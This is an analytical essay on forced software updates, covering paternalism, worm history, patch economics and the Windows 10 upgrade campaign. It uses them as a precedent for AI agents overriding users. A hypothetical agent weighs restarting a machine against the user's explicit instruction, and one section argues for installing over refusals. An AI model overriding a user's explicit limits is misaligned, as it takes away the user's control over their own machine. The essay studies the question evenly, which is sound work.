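# Forced software updates as a precedent for AI systems that override a user's choices

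## What forced updates are and the question they raise

A forced software update is a change that a software maker installs on a computer without its owner's agreement. The maker may never have offered a choice, or the owner may have refused the update and got it anyway. Google has updated its Chrome browser without asking since 2008, and Microsoft began forcing updates on home users of Windows in 2015. Makers usually cite safety, saying that the old version has a flaw criminals know about and that the new one would protect the owner better.

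A forced update can protect the user, but that doesn't settle whether the maker should go ahead with it. Adults turn down protection all the time, and other people mostly let them. The issue has become more pressing now that AI systems can operate a person's machine and start an update themselves. When may a system override someone's explicit refusal for that person's own safety, rather than for the safety of others?

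### What an update does

Many software mistakes are only a nuisance, but some let an outsider read files or take over the machine. A security update fixes a flaw that an attacker could use. A feature update changes what the software does for its user, for instance by moving a menu or adding an assistant. An owner may well want only the security updates, but makers do not always offer them separately. According to Microsoft's *Windows client updates, channels, and tools*, the regular "quality updates" for Windows combine security fixes with other fixes, and each update includes the earlier ones, so anyone who wants this month's security fix has to install the rest too.

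Windows also shows how updates usually get from maker to machine. A background program connects to Microsoft's servers to look for updates, at random intervals so that the machines do not all connect at once. It checks which updates suit the device and which ones the settings allow, then downloads them from a delivery network or other people's PCs. Because the file may have passed through many other machines, the computer checks it before installing anything. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and verifies a digital signature, which only the holder of the maker's secret key could have produced. Microsoft's *Windows Update security* points out that an encrypted connection would not be enough, because it cannot prove that nobody altered the file inside the delivery network.

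The computer then installs the files and, in most cases, has to restart. Until it does, it keeps running the old version, which still has the flaw. Microsoft's *How Windows Update works* says the device "might be insecure" during this time, so Windows usually restarts the machine by itself when automatic installation is on. The check and the download happen in the background, but a restart closes the owner's programs and stops whatever was running, so most disputes about updates are about the restart.

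The Update Framework is an open-source project that publishes designs for update systems. Its *Security* document requires a secure system to detect new updates promptly, download the correct files, and cause no harm by checking for or downloading them. The owner's agreement is not among these conditions, and a valid signature proves only who made a file, not whether anybody wants it.

### Why a fix also helps attackers

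Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, because attackers can compare the corrected code with the previous version and see which lines changed. Everyone who has not yet installed the fix is then running a program with a flaw that anyone can now locate.

Making use of that comparison once took skill and patience, but language models have reduced the need for both. *PoCEvolve* (2026) describes a system that produces working demonstrations of a flaw from the published fix alone. Criminals have automated the job too, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) recounts the group's description of a program found on an exposed server, next to data taken from victims. The program compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, drafted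 an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and ran it, with no human involved. Two months earlier, the group had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this kind in real use.

Riley also reports that security researchers using language models had working exploits within a day of the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers. Four days after the disclosure, the monitoring firm GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations. These were attacks on servers and web applications, so they are poor evidence of the risk to a home laptop. But the same mechanism applies to both. When a fix comes out, the risk to machines without it tends to rise, so an owner who declines the update will usually be less safe than before it came out.

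Attackers may not need the fix to find the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who found that AI agents could find a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, well before the public patch was available. Neither forced nor voluntary updates help during that interval, because there is nothing to install.

### Degrees of pressure

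Makers have several ways to get an update onto a machine. In rising order of pressure:

1. **Notice.** A message tells the owner, once, that an update is ready.
2. **Repeated reminder.** The message comes back every morning until the owner gives in.
3. **On by default.** Windows downloads updates in the background and, as Microsoft explained to its test users, applies them with the next monthly update if the user does nothing.
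4. **Postponement with a limit.** The owner can hold the update off for 35 days, and then it installs.
5. **No choice offered.** Windows installs new threat data for its built-in antivirus program as soon as it is available, according to Microsoft's *One restart a month for Windows updates* (2026).
6. **Action against an explicit refusal.** The owner has switched updates off, and the maker installs one all the same.

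Notices, reminders and defaults are what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls nudges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains that nudges change how a choice looks to people without forbidding any option. Users first lose an option when there is a limit on how long they can postpone an update.

An update can be forced by giving the user no choice or by installing it despite the user's refusal. A user who never had a choice has not expressed a view and may not mind the update. Overriding a user means carrying out an action the user has explicitly refused, either by saying so or through a setting. Silence is not a refusal, and neither is clicking "later", although clicking it repeatedly comes close.

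Windows also installs updates to its AI components right away, and Microsoft gives the same reason as it does for antivirus data, which is to keep the device protected. Safety is a less obvious reason for giving users no choice about AI components.

### From manual patches to the present

Pressure on owners grew for about two decades and has lately eased a little, at least on Windows.

- **1990s.** Owners found fixes themselves and installed them by hand. With Windows 98 came a website that listed the ones a machine lacked.
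- **2003.** The Slammer and Blaster worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread through flaws that Microsoft had already fixed.
- **2004.** A large free update to Windows XP, Service Pack 2, pressed owners to turn on automatic updating.
- **2008.** Google released its Chrome browser, which installed new versions in the background without asking. Mozilla's Firefox went the same way in 2012.
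- **2015.** Windows 10 reached home users without a setting for declining updates. They got a pause of up to 35 days in 2019.
- **2025.** Free security fixes for Windows 10 stopped on 14 October, although the machines still work, according to Microsoft's *Windows Update FAQ*.
- **2026.** Since July, Windows 11 users have been able to renew the 35-day pause as often as they like, provided they do it by hand each time. Windows Central's *Windows 11's latest update will let you pause updates indefinitely* (2026) also lists a new form of rollback, which returns a machine to an earlier working state.

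### Paternalism and the harm principle

Philosophers call it paternalism when someone interferes with a person for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it more strictly as interfering with another's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because one believes this will make them better off or serve their interests. In the broad sense, the party interfering can be a state, an institution or a private person.

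A forced update lacks the owner's consent and interferes with what owners do with their own machines. Whether it is paternalistic then depends on the motive. A maker acts paternalistically if it installs a fix to save the owner's files, but not if it installs the same fix to stop the computer from attacking a hospital, because that harm would fall on people who had no say in the owner's choice. Economists call such harm an externality. Many updates serve both purposes, as well as the maker's convenience. The encyclopedia raises the question of whether the word "only" is too strong for cases with mixed reasons.

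Discussions of hard and soft paternalism usually start from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. On his account, as *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) puts it, hard paternalism interferes with people's voluntary choices about matters that concern only themselves, while soft paternalism interferes with choices about such matters only when they are substantially nonvoluntary. A person who is misinformed or delirious, for example, may not be choosing voluntarily in this sense. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism and accepted soft paternalism. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* discusses this position in criminal law, where it means that harm to oneself is never a good reason to forbid a voluntary act, but always a good reason to forbid one that is less than substantially voluntary.

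If an owner refuses an update because the message looks like a scam, a soft paternalist may pause the process, explain that the message is genuine, and ask again. If the owner still refuses, the soft paternalist must accept that. A hard paternalist may install the update anyway, at least sometimes.

The kind of mistake the owner is making, if any, also matters. The encyclopedia distinguishes "weak" paternalists, who would correct only people's choice of means, from "strong" ones, who would also correct their ends. An owner who refuses updates in the belief that antivirus software is enough is wrong about the facts, and the refusal defeats the owner's own wish for a safe computer. Only a strong paternalist would override an owner who understands the risk and accepts it for the sake of an uninterrupted week of work.

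John Stuart Mill, by contrast, held in *On Liberty* (1859) that the only purpose that justifies using power over a member of a civilised community against his will is "to prevent harm to others". Under this harm principle, harm to others can justify interference but does not always do so. For example, a candidate who wins a competitive examination disappoints all the losers, but society should not protect them from that.

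In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill describes a man about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill argues that a public officer, or anyone else, may seize the man and turn him back. He sees no real loss of liberty in this, since liberty means doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

But if the bridge is only risky, Mill argued, nobody except the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger, and others should warn him but not stop him. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly. So whether to seize the man or only warn him depends on how certain the harm is, whether there is time to warn him, and whether he is able to weigh the danger.

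The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the bridge example to distinguish soft from hard paternalism. The man speaks only Japanese, and nobody nearby can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the bridge. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist has to let him, but a hard paternalist may still stop him.

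A computer with a known flaw is more like the risky bridge than the collapsing one, because the flaw makes a break-in more likely but not certain, and there is time to display a warning. As far as harm to the owner goes, Mill's reasoning favours a warning over a forced installation. It would even support making the warning compulsory. Mill thought the law could require a label on poison without violating anyone's liberty, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the bottle is dangerous.

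The comparison is weaker in two places. The man at the bridge hears the shout, but a computer owner may close the warning unread, and it is doubtful whether that owner has been warned. The bridge's collapse would also harm only the man crossing it, while an infected computer can attack other people's machines. Under the harm principle, that is a reason to interfere regardless of the owner's own good.

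### The same choice for an AI agent

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer for a user by clicking, typing or running commands. The user sets a task, and the agent carries it out within its scope of autonomy, the set of actions the user has agreed it may take without asking again. An agent with enough access can open the update settings or run the update command just as the user can. It can therefore be in the position software makers have been in for years, able to install a fix the owner has declined and with some reason to think the fix would help.

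Suppose a user has a long simulation running and tells the agent on Tuesday, "Do not update or restart until Friday." On Wednesday the agent comes across a bulletin in which the operating system's maker announces a fix for a flaw that attackers are exploiting in the version on this machine. Installing the fix requires a restart, which would kill the simulation. The agent could message the user and wait for an answer, or it could install the fix.

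The instruction is an explicit refusal with a date on it. The user gave it before the bulletin came out, so a soft paternalist could fairly ask whether the user would say the same thing today. But people who put off updates generally know that updates fix something, and this user may have accepted this sort of risk for three days. The wording of the instruction doesn't show whether they did, but the user could clarify if the message reaches them in time.

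People have defended four broad positions on forced updates. The first is that makers should install security updates even when the owner refuses, because an unprotected machine endangers other people as well as its owner. The second is that the owner's refusal is final, because both the machine and the decision belong to the owner. A third, middle position is that updates should install automatically by default, but owners should keep the right to refuse or postpone them. The fourth allows makers to override a refusal only to prevent physical injury, and lets owners decide for themselves whether to risk losing files or money.

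## The case for installing over a refusal

Supporters of forced security updates point out that attackers often use a computer they control to attack someone else. An owner who declines a fix therefore also risks other people's files and money, and Mill's harm principle does not protect that choice. Supporters add that asking owners is too slow, because attackers may need only days or weeks to exploit a flaw, and many owners take longer to agree or never do.

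### Harm to other people

A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker controls remotely. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany took down the infrastructure behind four botnets, which KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported had compromised more than three million devices such as routers and web cameras. The operators used them to flood targets with traffic until they went offline. Some floods reached about 30 terabits per second, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. One camera contributes very little to such a flood, and its owner may never notice anything wrong.

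Other criminals sell access to the computers they infect. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes a group that used infected machines to infect others, then sold access to the new ones to ransomware gangs, which lock up files and demand payment. The malware has infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and the ransomware attacks cost at least 44 American victims about $28.8 million. But Gootloader often got in by tricking people into downloading it, which updates do little to prevent.

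Worms fit the argument better because they spread through the flaw itself, and each infected machine searches for others to infect. Three of the most damaging worms struck after Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw each one used.

| Worm | Fix published | Attack began | Gap | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 days | More than 100,000 Windows machines in a week; 19 research universities spent about $300,000 each on recovery |
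| Conficker | 23 October 2008 | 21 November 2008 | 29 days | Millions of machines, some of them in hospitals and armed forces |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 days | More than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries; disruption at a third of England's hospital trusts |

In its first hours, the Blaster worm doubled its reach about every nine minutes. On certain dates it made infected machines flood one of Microsoft's Windows update addresses. In January 2004 Microsoft released a tool that removed the worm and installed the fix, and said the tool had helped clean eight million computers. Yet monitoring of unused internet addresses showed little change in the worm's activity, and Blaster was still spreading that August. The owners of the computers still infected either did not know about the infection or did not care, and a voluntary tool was unlikely to reach them.

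The Conficker worm infected some computers whose owners had refused updates for a good reason. Hospital managers in Sheffield had switched off automatic updates on about 8,000 computers after machines restarted during surgery, and Conficker then infected more than 800 of them. Installing the fix would not have fully protected them, since later versions of the worm also spread through weak passwords and USB sticks.

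WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom. English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments, so much of the harm fell on patients, who had no say in how the hospitals ran their computers. But the hospitals managed their own updates, as large organisations generally still do, so a policy of forcing updates on home users, like the one Microsoft adopted in 2015, would not have applied to them.

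### How fast silent updates arrive

The classic evidence that asking users first is too slow comes from web browsers, which send their version number with each page request. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, Duebendorfer and Frei (2009) used Google's server logs to count the versions in use each day. For 21 days after each new release, they measured what share of users had the latest version.

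In *New Browser Security Paper*, a post to a security mailing list, Frei (2009) reported that Chrome, which updated silently, had the highest share of up-to-date users, at 97%. Firefox, which asked its users, reached 85%. Safari reached 53%, and Opera, whose users had to reinstall the whole program, reached 24%. If a worm as quick as Blaster had attacked these browsers, about 76% of Opera users would still have been exposed, compared with 3% of Chrome users.

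Duebendorfer worked for Google, which makes Chrome. Chrome was then less than a year old, so its users may have been unusually keen on new software. The comparison also doesn't separate users who refused an update from those who didn't get round to reinstalling, which was probably the case for many Opera users. Firefox reached 85% while still asking users, so most of the gain came from making updates easy. No longer asking added at most 12 percentage points, and some of those users would have agreed a week later.

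Google has moved from releasing a major version of Chrome every four weeks to one every two, according to CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), a daily bulletin from Austria's computer emergency team. Major versions bring new features as well as fixes, and Chrome installs both without asking the user.

Recent figures on slow patching mostly concern organisations. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be using. American officials quoted by CyberScoop cite a lower median from Verizon, 43 days. Verizon also found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38% the year before. An organisation has to test a fix and install it on thousands of machines, so these delays are a poor guide to how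 long a person at home would take.

### Why owners install too few updates

Even a well-informed owner can have good reason to skip an update that would be worth installing for society as a whole. Suppose an update costs the owner $10 in lost time. Without it, the machine has a 2% chance of infection, and an infection would cost the owner $300 and other people $500.

The owner's expected loss from skipping the update is 2% of $300, or $6. That is less than the $10 saved by skipping, so the owner skips. Other people's expected loss is 2% of $500, or $10. Counting everyone, skipping saves $10 and costs $16, a net loss of $6. If a million owners make the same choice, the loss is $6 million, although none of them has made a mistake. A better warning would not change their minds, because they already understand the risk to themselves.

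This is the standard economic argument for interfering when there is an externality, but it doesn't settle how to interfere. Three owners with the same risks as before might face different costs from an update: $4, $10 and $40. The third owner is halfway through a week-long calculation that a restart would destroy. Each update prevents $16 of expected harm, $6 of it to the owner.

| Policy | Who installs | Total cost | Harm prevented | Net gain |
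|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | The $4 owner | $4 | $16 | $12 |
| Mandatory installation | All three | $54 | $48 | −$6 |
| $5 rebate for installing | The $4 and $10 owners | $14 | $32 | $18 |

The rebate doesn't count as a cost because it only moves money from one person to another. With it, the $10 owner installs the update, now paying $5 to avoid a $6 risk, while the $40 owner still declines. Mandatory installation does worse than no policy because of that one owner. If that owner's cost were $12 instead of $40, forcing everyone to install would give a net gain of $22 and beat the $5 rebate. So the case for forcing updates depends heavily on how much trouble they cause the people who least want them, including when an update is faulty.

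### Rebates, taxes and mandatory patching

August and Tunca (2006), in *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, modelled a software market in which installing a fix costs the user something and unpatched users make the network more dangerous for one another. Someone who skips a fix is therefore safer when most other people install it, which tempts more people to skip.

They compared four policies:

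- **Self-patching.** Users decide for themselves, with no reward or penalty.
- **Mandatory patching.** Everyone who uses the software must install the fix.
- **Patching rebate.** Users who install the fix get money back.
- **Usage tax.** Everyone pays to use the software.

For software that people buy, a rebate is the best policy when both the security risk and the cost of patching are high, whether the goal is the vendor's profit or the greatest total benefit. If either the risk or the cost is low, self-patching is best. For free software, which includes most web browsers, a usage tax is generally best, but a rebate does better when risk and cost are both low.

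Mandatory patching is not the best policy in any of these cases. According to a seminar summary of *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, such policies "generally decrease vendor profits and social welfare". Tunca told Government Technology that patches are often hard to install, so users lose time fixing problems or pay technicians to do it. A mandate doesn't remove these burdens, so some users comply at a loss and others may give up the software. A usage tax drives away people who get little out of the software, who also have the least reason to maintain it.

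In 2006 installing a fix often took an afternoon, and automatic updating has removed much of that work. Supporters of forced updates can fairly argue that mandatory patching would work better now. But easier patching also makes people more willing to patch voluntarily, and the remaining burden falls mainly on people who could lose something from a restart or a changed program.

*Market Segmentation and Software Security* studies a policy closer to today's disputes, in which the vendor charges buyers extra for the right to control their own updates. The vendor respects the refusals of buyers who pay for that right, while those who give it up pay less and get updates automatically. The policy greatly reduces the number of unpatched machines and raises profits. It can still leave society worse off when automatic patching is cheap, partly because the pricing pushes some people out of the market.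 It does more good where few people had automatic updates before.

### Less time to install a fix

Supporters of forced updates have a stronger argument about speed than they had in 2009. Google's security researchers track the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack on the flaw. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the latest figure at an estimated −7 days, which means that the first known attack comes, on average, about a week before the fix.

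Updating quickly still helps, because more attackers arrive once the fix is out. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint software before the July 2025 fix, and three more did so afterward. One group used the flaws to spread ransomware. A fast update would have stopped some of these attackers but not all.

AI accounts for part of the change. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first attack code for an unknown flaw that the company believes criminals developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have stopped them. Microsoft uses a different measure, the time from the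 discovery of a flaw to a working attack, and its 2026 median is under 24 hours, according to Blake's *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (2026).

The attack on PaperCut's print servers shows how little time owners may have to update. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes one operator directing a few hundred AI agents. The agents had nothing prepared and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and the total reached 395 organisations, about half of them schools, in 48 countries. The operator started four days after the flaws became public, while Windows lets an owner postpone an update for 35 days. However, a home laptop is harder to reach than a print server.

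Security agencies have responded by asking for faster updates, at least for the worst flaws. On 10 June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer others (CISA, 2026). Agencies must fix the most urgent flaws, such as one that gives an attacker total control of a device exposed to the internet, within three days. They have until 7 December to adopt the timetable (*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, 2026). The order doesn't bind companies or households, but CISA "strongly encourages" others to do the same, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

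CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. If most households are at all similar, an emergency can justify rushing a few fixes a year, but not everything in a monthly update.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects many more fixes soon because AI is uncovering flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for 'vulnerability patch wave'* reports that the centre favours automatic updates and "hot patching", which fixes a program while it runs. By removing the restart, hot patching would avoid much of the cost to the $40 owner. The centre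 calls its approach "update by default" and makes exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. Neither agency has asked software makers to override owners who say no.

### Repairs the owner never asked for

People other than the software's maker have also repaired strangers' machines. On 18 August 2003, a week after Blaster appeared, an unknown programmer released a worm called Welchia that broke in through the same flaw, removed Blaster and downloaded Microsoft's fix. Its author presumably meant well, and each successful repair left one fewer machine to attack others.

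But Welchia also did a lot of damage. It crashed a system service on Windows 2000 machines and installed a file server that weakened their security, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *White Hat Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (2003). When many computers in one company downloaded the fix at once, the traffic could bring down the whole network, according to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*. Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, relayed a report that the worm had made three quarters of a US Navy and Marine Corps network unusable. He thought this should put an end to the idea of "defensive worms". Welchia's author could not test it on all those networks and had no way to recall it.

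The FBI has since done something similar, with a judge's permission and much more care. In early 2021 hackers used flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers to plant web shells, small programs that let them control a server remotely. Microsoft released fixes and detection tools in March, but hundreds of American servers still had web shells at the end of the month. The Justice Department (2021) announced that the FBI then used each shell to send a command that made the server delete it. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* pointed out that the FBI did this without first telling the owners or getting their consent.

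The next case involved PlugX, spying software that hackers backed by the Chinese government had put on thousands of Windows computers. French police and the security company Sekoia found that they could order PlugX to delete itself. According to the Justice Department, the FBI tested the command to make sure it did not affect anything else, obtained nine warrants and removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks by January 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that the wider campaign sent 59,475 clean-up commands in ten countries.

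In April 2026 the FBI changed settings on home and office routers after Russian military intelligence had redirected their internet lookups to its own servers to steal passwords. "Sounding the alarm wasn't enough," an FBI official said in the Justice Department's announcement. The FBI restored the lookups and blocked the route the hackers had used. Owners could reverse the changes by pressing the reset button. The FBI left owners to update the routers' firmware, their built-in software, though iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* calls the operation patching.

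| Operation | What the FBI removed or changed | What it left to owners | How owners heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, 2021 | Web shells on hundreds of servers | Installing the fix; finding any other malware | Email from the FBI, or through a provider |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | Malware on about 4,258 computers and networks | Security updates and antivirus software | Through internet providers |
| Routers, 2026 | Hijacked settings and the hackers' way in | Updating firmware; replacing old routers | Through internet providers |

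The Gootloader operation of November 2026 removed malware from more than 100 servers, again with a court's authorisation. The Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit, worked with internet providers to find other infected machines and help notify their owners.

These operations only partly support the case for forced updates. They confirm that a government will change a private machine without asking the owner when criminals or spies are using it. But the FBI was mostly removing an intruder's work, which hardly any owner would want to keep and many didn't know was there, not overriding an explicit refusal. Even when a hostile army was using the routers, the FBI did not install the manufacturer's update.

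Sometimes the authorities can protect others without touching the owner's machine. At the end of August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike and several governments disrupted Sality, a botnet dating from 2003. They diverted the traffic between infected machines and seized internet addresses the operators used, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. They left it to internet providers and response teams to help owners clean up.

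### Where the argument stops

The argument from harm to others applies to fixes for flaws that attackers could use against other people, but not to a new menu or an assistant that arrives in the same package. A software maker that relies on this argument therefore has a reason to offer security fixes separately. The argument also weakens as more machines update automatically, because a worm spreads poorly when nearly every machine it reaches has the fix, and the few remaining refusals add less to the danger.

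Even when refusing an update endangers others, there may be alternatives to installing it by force. An internet provider could cut an infected computer off from the network until its owner cleans it. This protects other people and lets the owner keep the old software, though the computer is offline in the meantime. It would be too slow against a worm whose infections double every nine minutes, so the case for installing at once is strongest there.

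Some flaws threaten only the owner, such as one that lets a thief who has stolen a laptop read the files on it. Without the $10 of expected harm to other people in the earlier example, the owner is risking only their own $6 to save $10. Anyone who still wants to install the update over the owner's refusal has to show that the owner has misjudged those numbers, or that the owner's own good can justify overriding an informed choice. Blaster and WannaCry are not evidence for either claim.

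## The case for treating the owner's refusal as final

Free-software campaigners, digital-rights groups and at least one computer maker hold that nobody should install an update once the owner has declined it. They reason that the computer belongs to the owner, who knows best what it is for and what a restart would interrupt. They add that a maker able to install safety fixes without permission will sooner or later use the same power for something else.

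### Whose computer it is

The Free Software Foundation campaigns for software that anyone may run, study, change and share. Its ally the GNU Project publishes *Proprietary Back Doors*, a long list of products that their makers can alter remotely through what the project calls a back door. The list includes Windows, because Microsoft can push any change it likes through the update system. The project holds that using a back door is "always wrong", even when the change does no harm, because no developer should have that power over users. In 2011 it objected to Google's ability to delete apps from Android phones, though it accepted that Google had not yet misused this power.

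Owners of proprietary software cannot read its code, so they have to take the maker's word for what an update contains. The GNU Project's *Proprietary Insecurity* says a corrected version may bring "new malicious functionalities as well as bug fixes". Writing for the Free Software Foundation before free security fixes for Windows 10 ended, Wilson (2025) urged owners to switch to a free-software system that lets them "run their computer as they wish".

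Purism, which sells laptops and phones with free software on them, compares consumer technology companies to employers. An employer may control its employees' computers remotely because it bought them and the employees signed an agreement saying so. Consumer technology companies have taken the same powers over machines that their customers bought. Purism accepts that automatic security updates seem sensible, since nobody can keep track of every flaw in every program, but it objects that makers switch them on without asking and then add advertising or new features. In Purism's view, accepting a licence agreement does not count as permission, because a customer who rejects it cannot use the computer at all. Purism wants makers to explain the change in a prompt and wait for an answer. It sells its products on this promise, but its commercial interest does not remove the difference between an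 employer's machine and a customer's.

The owner's knowledge matters because each owner has a rough idea of what an update would cost them, while the maker can't tell one owner's machine from another's. In the earlier example, an update cost three owners $4, $10 and $40, and prevented $6 of expected harm to each. For their own sake, only the $4 owner should install it, for a gain of $2. If the maker installs it on all three machines for the owners' own good, the owners together lose $54 to avoid $18 of expected harm.

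Treating a refusal as final still leaves room for persuasion. In a 2016 newsletter item about Windows 10, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, said there was nothing wrong with encouraging people to upgrade, "but the user should always be in control".

### The Windows 10 upgrade campaign

Microsoft released Windows 10 on 29 July 2015 and offered it free for a year to people running Windows 7 or 8.1. It was a new operating system, and the old ones were still getting security fixes, so an owner could turn it down and stay protected. Microsoft wanted Windows 10 on a billion devices. It made money when people used the new system's links to its search engine, Bing, though its executives also believed Windows 10 was more secure, according to DW's *Windows 10 upgrade row settled* (2016).

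The campaign began before the release with an icon in the corner of the screen that invited people to "reserve" a copy. Some owners worked out how to remove it. EFF's *A Deep Dive* says Microsoft then kept changing the program behind the icon and bundling it with security patches, so owners who installed the patches had to remove it again.

Next, Microsoft downloaded the installation files in the background. People who had not agreed to the upgrade received up to six gigabytes, according to a later statement by a German consumer association, translated in Wccftech's *Microsoft Promises to Never Again Automatically Download Windows 10 Update Files*. That autumn the head of Windows, Terry Myerson, wrote that customers could "choose to upgrade or decline the offer". But in October Microsoft announced that it would send the upgrade to all eligible PCs and automatically start the installation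 process, which it began doing in February 2016. Later it started scheduling the upgrade, and complaints rose sharply, according to CIO's *Customer wins $10K judgement from Microsoft over unauthorized Windows 10 upgrade*.

The best-known step changed what happened when an owner clicked the red X in the corner of the upgrade window. Clicking it had cancelled the upgrade. From the spring of 2016, it still closed the window, but Microsoft also treated the click as agreement to the download, according to Silicon UK. CIO dates the change to March and EFF to May. An owner who closes a window may mean "no" or "not now", but hardly ever means "yes". The upgrade could also start if the owner did nothing, according to a PC World writer quoted in *‘Sneaky’ Microsoft Windows 10 Updates Raise Ruckus* (Darrow, 2016).

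eWeek's *Forced Windows 10 Upgrade Cost Microsoft $10,000* (2016) reports that some people exceeded their internet data limits and that an engineer found a software-controlled radio no longer worked. EFF describes a wildlife conservation group in Africa whose members feared that an upgrade during a mission could endanger their lives.

The campaign also made some computers less secure. Darrow reports that angry users switched off automatic updates, and EFF says that some people stopped trusting security updates and went without them. Neither gives numbers, so the harm may have been small next to the benefit of moving hundreds of millions of machines to a newer system. But a maker that overrides refusals for safety has to weigh the added risk to people who respond by refusing all updates.

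Microsoft withdrew the window in late June 2016, about a month before the free offer ended, and added a clearly marked button for declining. In December its marketing chief, Chris Capossela, discussed the campaign on a podcast. Techdirt's *Microsoft Finally Admits Its Malware-Style Windows 10 Upgrade Sales Pitch* quotes him as saying that the company wanted people on Windows 10 "from a security perspective". He thought it had struck the right balance for much of the year, except when the red X "didn't mean cancel". BetaNews' *Microsoft admits its aggressive Windows 10 push was a low point* quotes him as saying that within a couple of hours "we knew that we had gone too far".

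If so, Microsoft was slow to act on it. OnMSFT reports that the fix took two weeks. Capossela expressed regret only for the window that misled people, not for the downloads nobody had asked for or the upgrades Microsoft had scheduled by itself.

### What Goldstein won

Teri Goldstein ran a travel agency in Sausalito, California, on a Windows 7 computer. In August 2015 it tried to upgrade itself to Windows 10, which she said she had never approved. The upgrade failed repeatedly and left the computer crashing often through her busiest season. CIO reports that she put her lost business and extra expenses at $17,000. Microsoft's support staff could not repair the computer, and in January the company offered her $150.

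Goldstein took the case to a small claims court. Microsoft sent an employee from a local shop instead of a lawyer. Goldstein brought several years of revenue records, relied on California's commercial code and argued that she had not consented to the upgrade. In March 2016 the court awarded her $10,000, the most she could ask for. Microsoft planned to appeal but then paid, saying it wanted "to avoid the expense of further litigation".

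The judgment established that Microsoft owed Goldstein money, but it did not make forced updates unlawful, because a small claims judgment sets no precedent and Microsoft had barely defended itself. Her losses came from an upgrade that broke her computer, so an owner whose unwanted upgrade went smoothly would have had little to claim. She also had not refused the upgrade, since by her account nobody had asked her, and the red X trick came months later.

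In Germany, the consumer association of Baden-Württemberg sent Microsoft a cease-and-desist letter over the forced downloads and took the company to court in 2016, as Windows Central's *Microsoft promises no more 'forced downloads' in German Windows 10 case* reports. The case ended without a ruling. Microsoft signed a declaration that it would not download installation files for a new operating system without the user's consent, according to BornCity's *Forced Windows 10 Upgrades*. The association did not have to prove that anyone's computer had broken, so the promise comes closer than Goldstein's award to satisfying the ownership argument. But it covers only new operating systems, not monthly security updates.

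### A Mac that updated itself

Deceptive consent screens have also appeared outside Microsoft, and more recently than 2016. Howard Oakley, who writes about the inner workings of Macs, investigated an update on his own computer in The Eclectic Light Company's *How your Mac can update macOS when you don’t want it to* (2025). He had set his ageing iMac Pro not to install updates automatically. The previous update had caused a series of shutdowns, so he wanted to leave the machine alone until he had moved to a new one. He declined macOS 15.2, 15.3 and 15.3.1.

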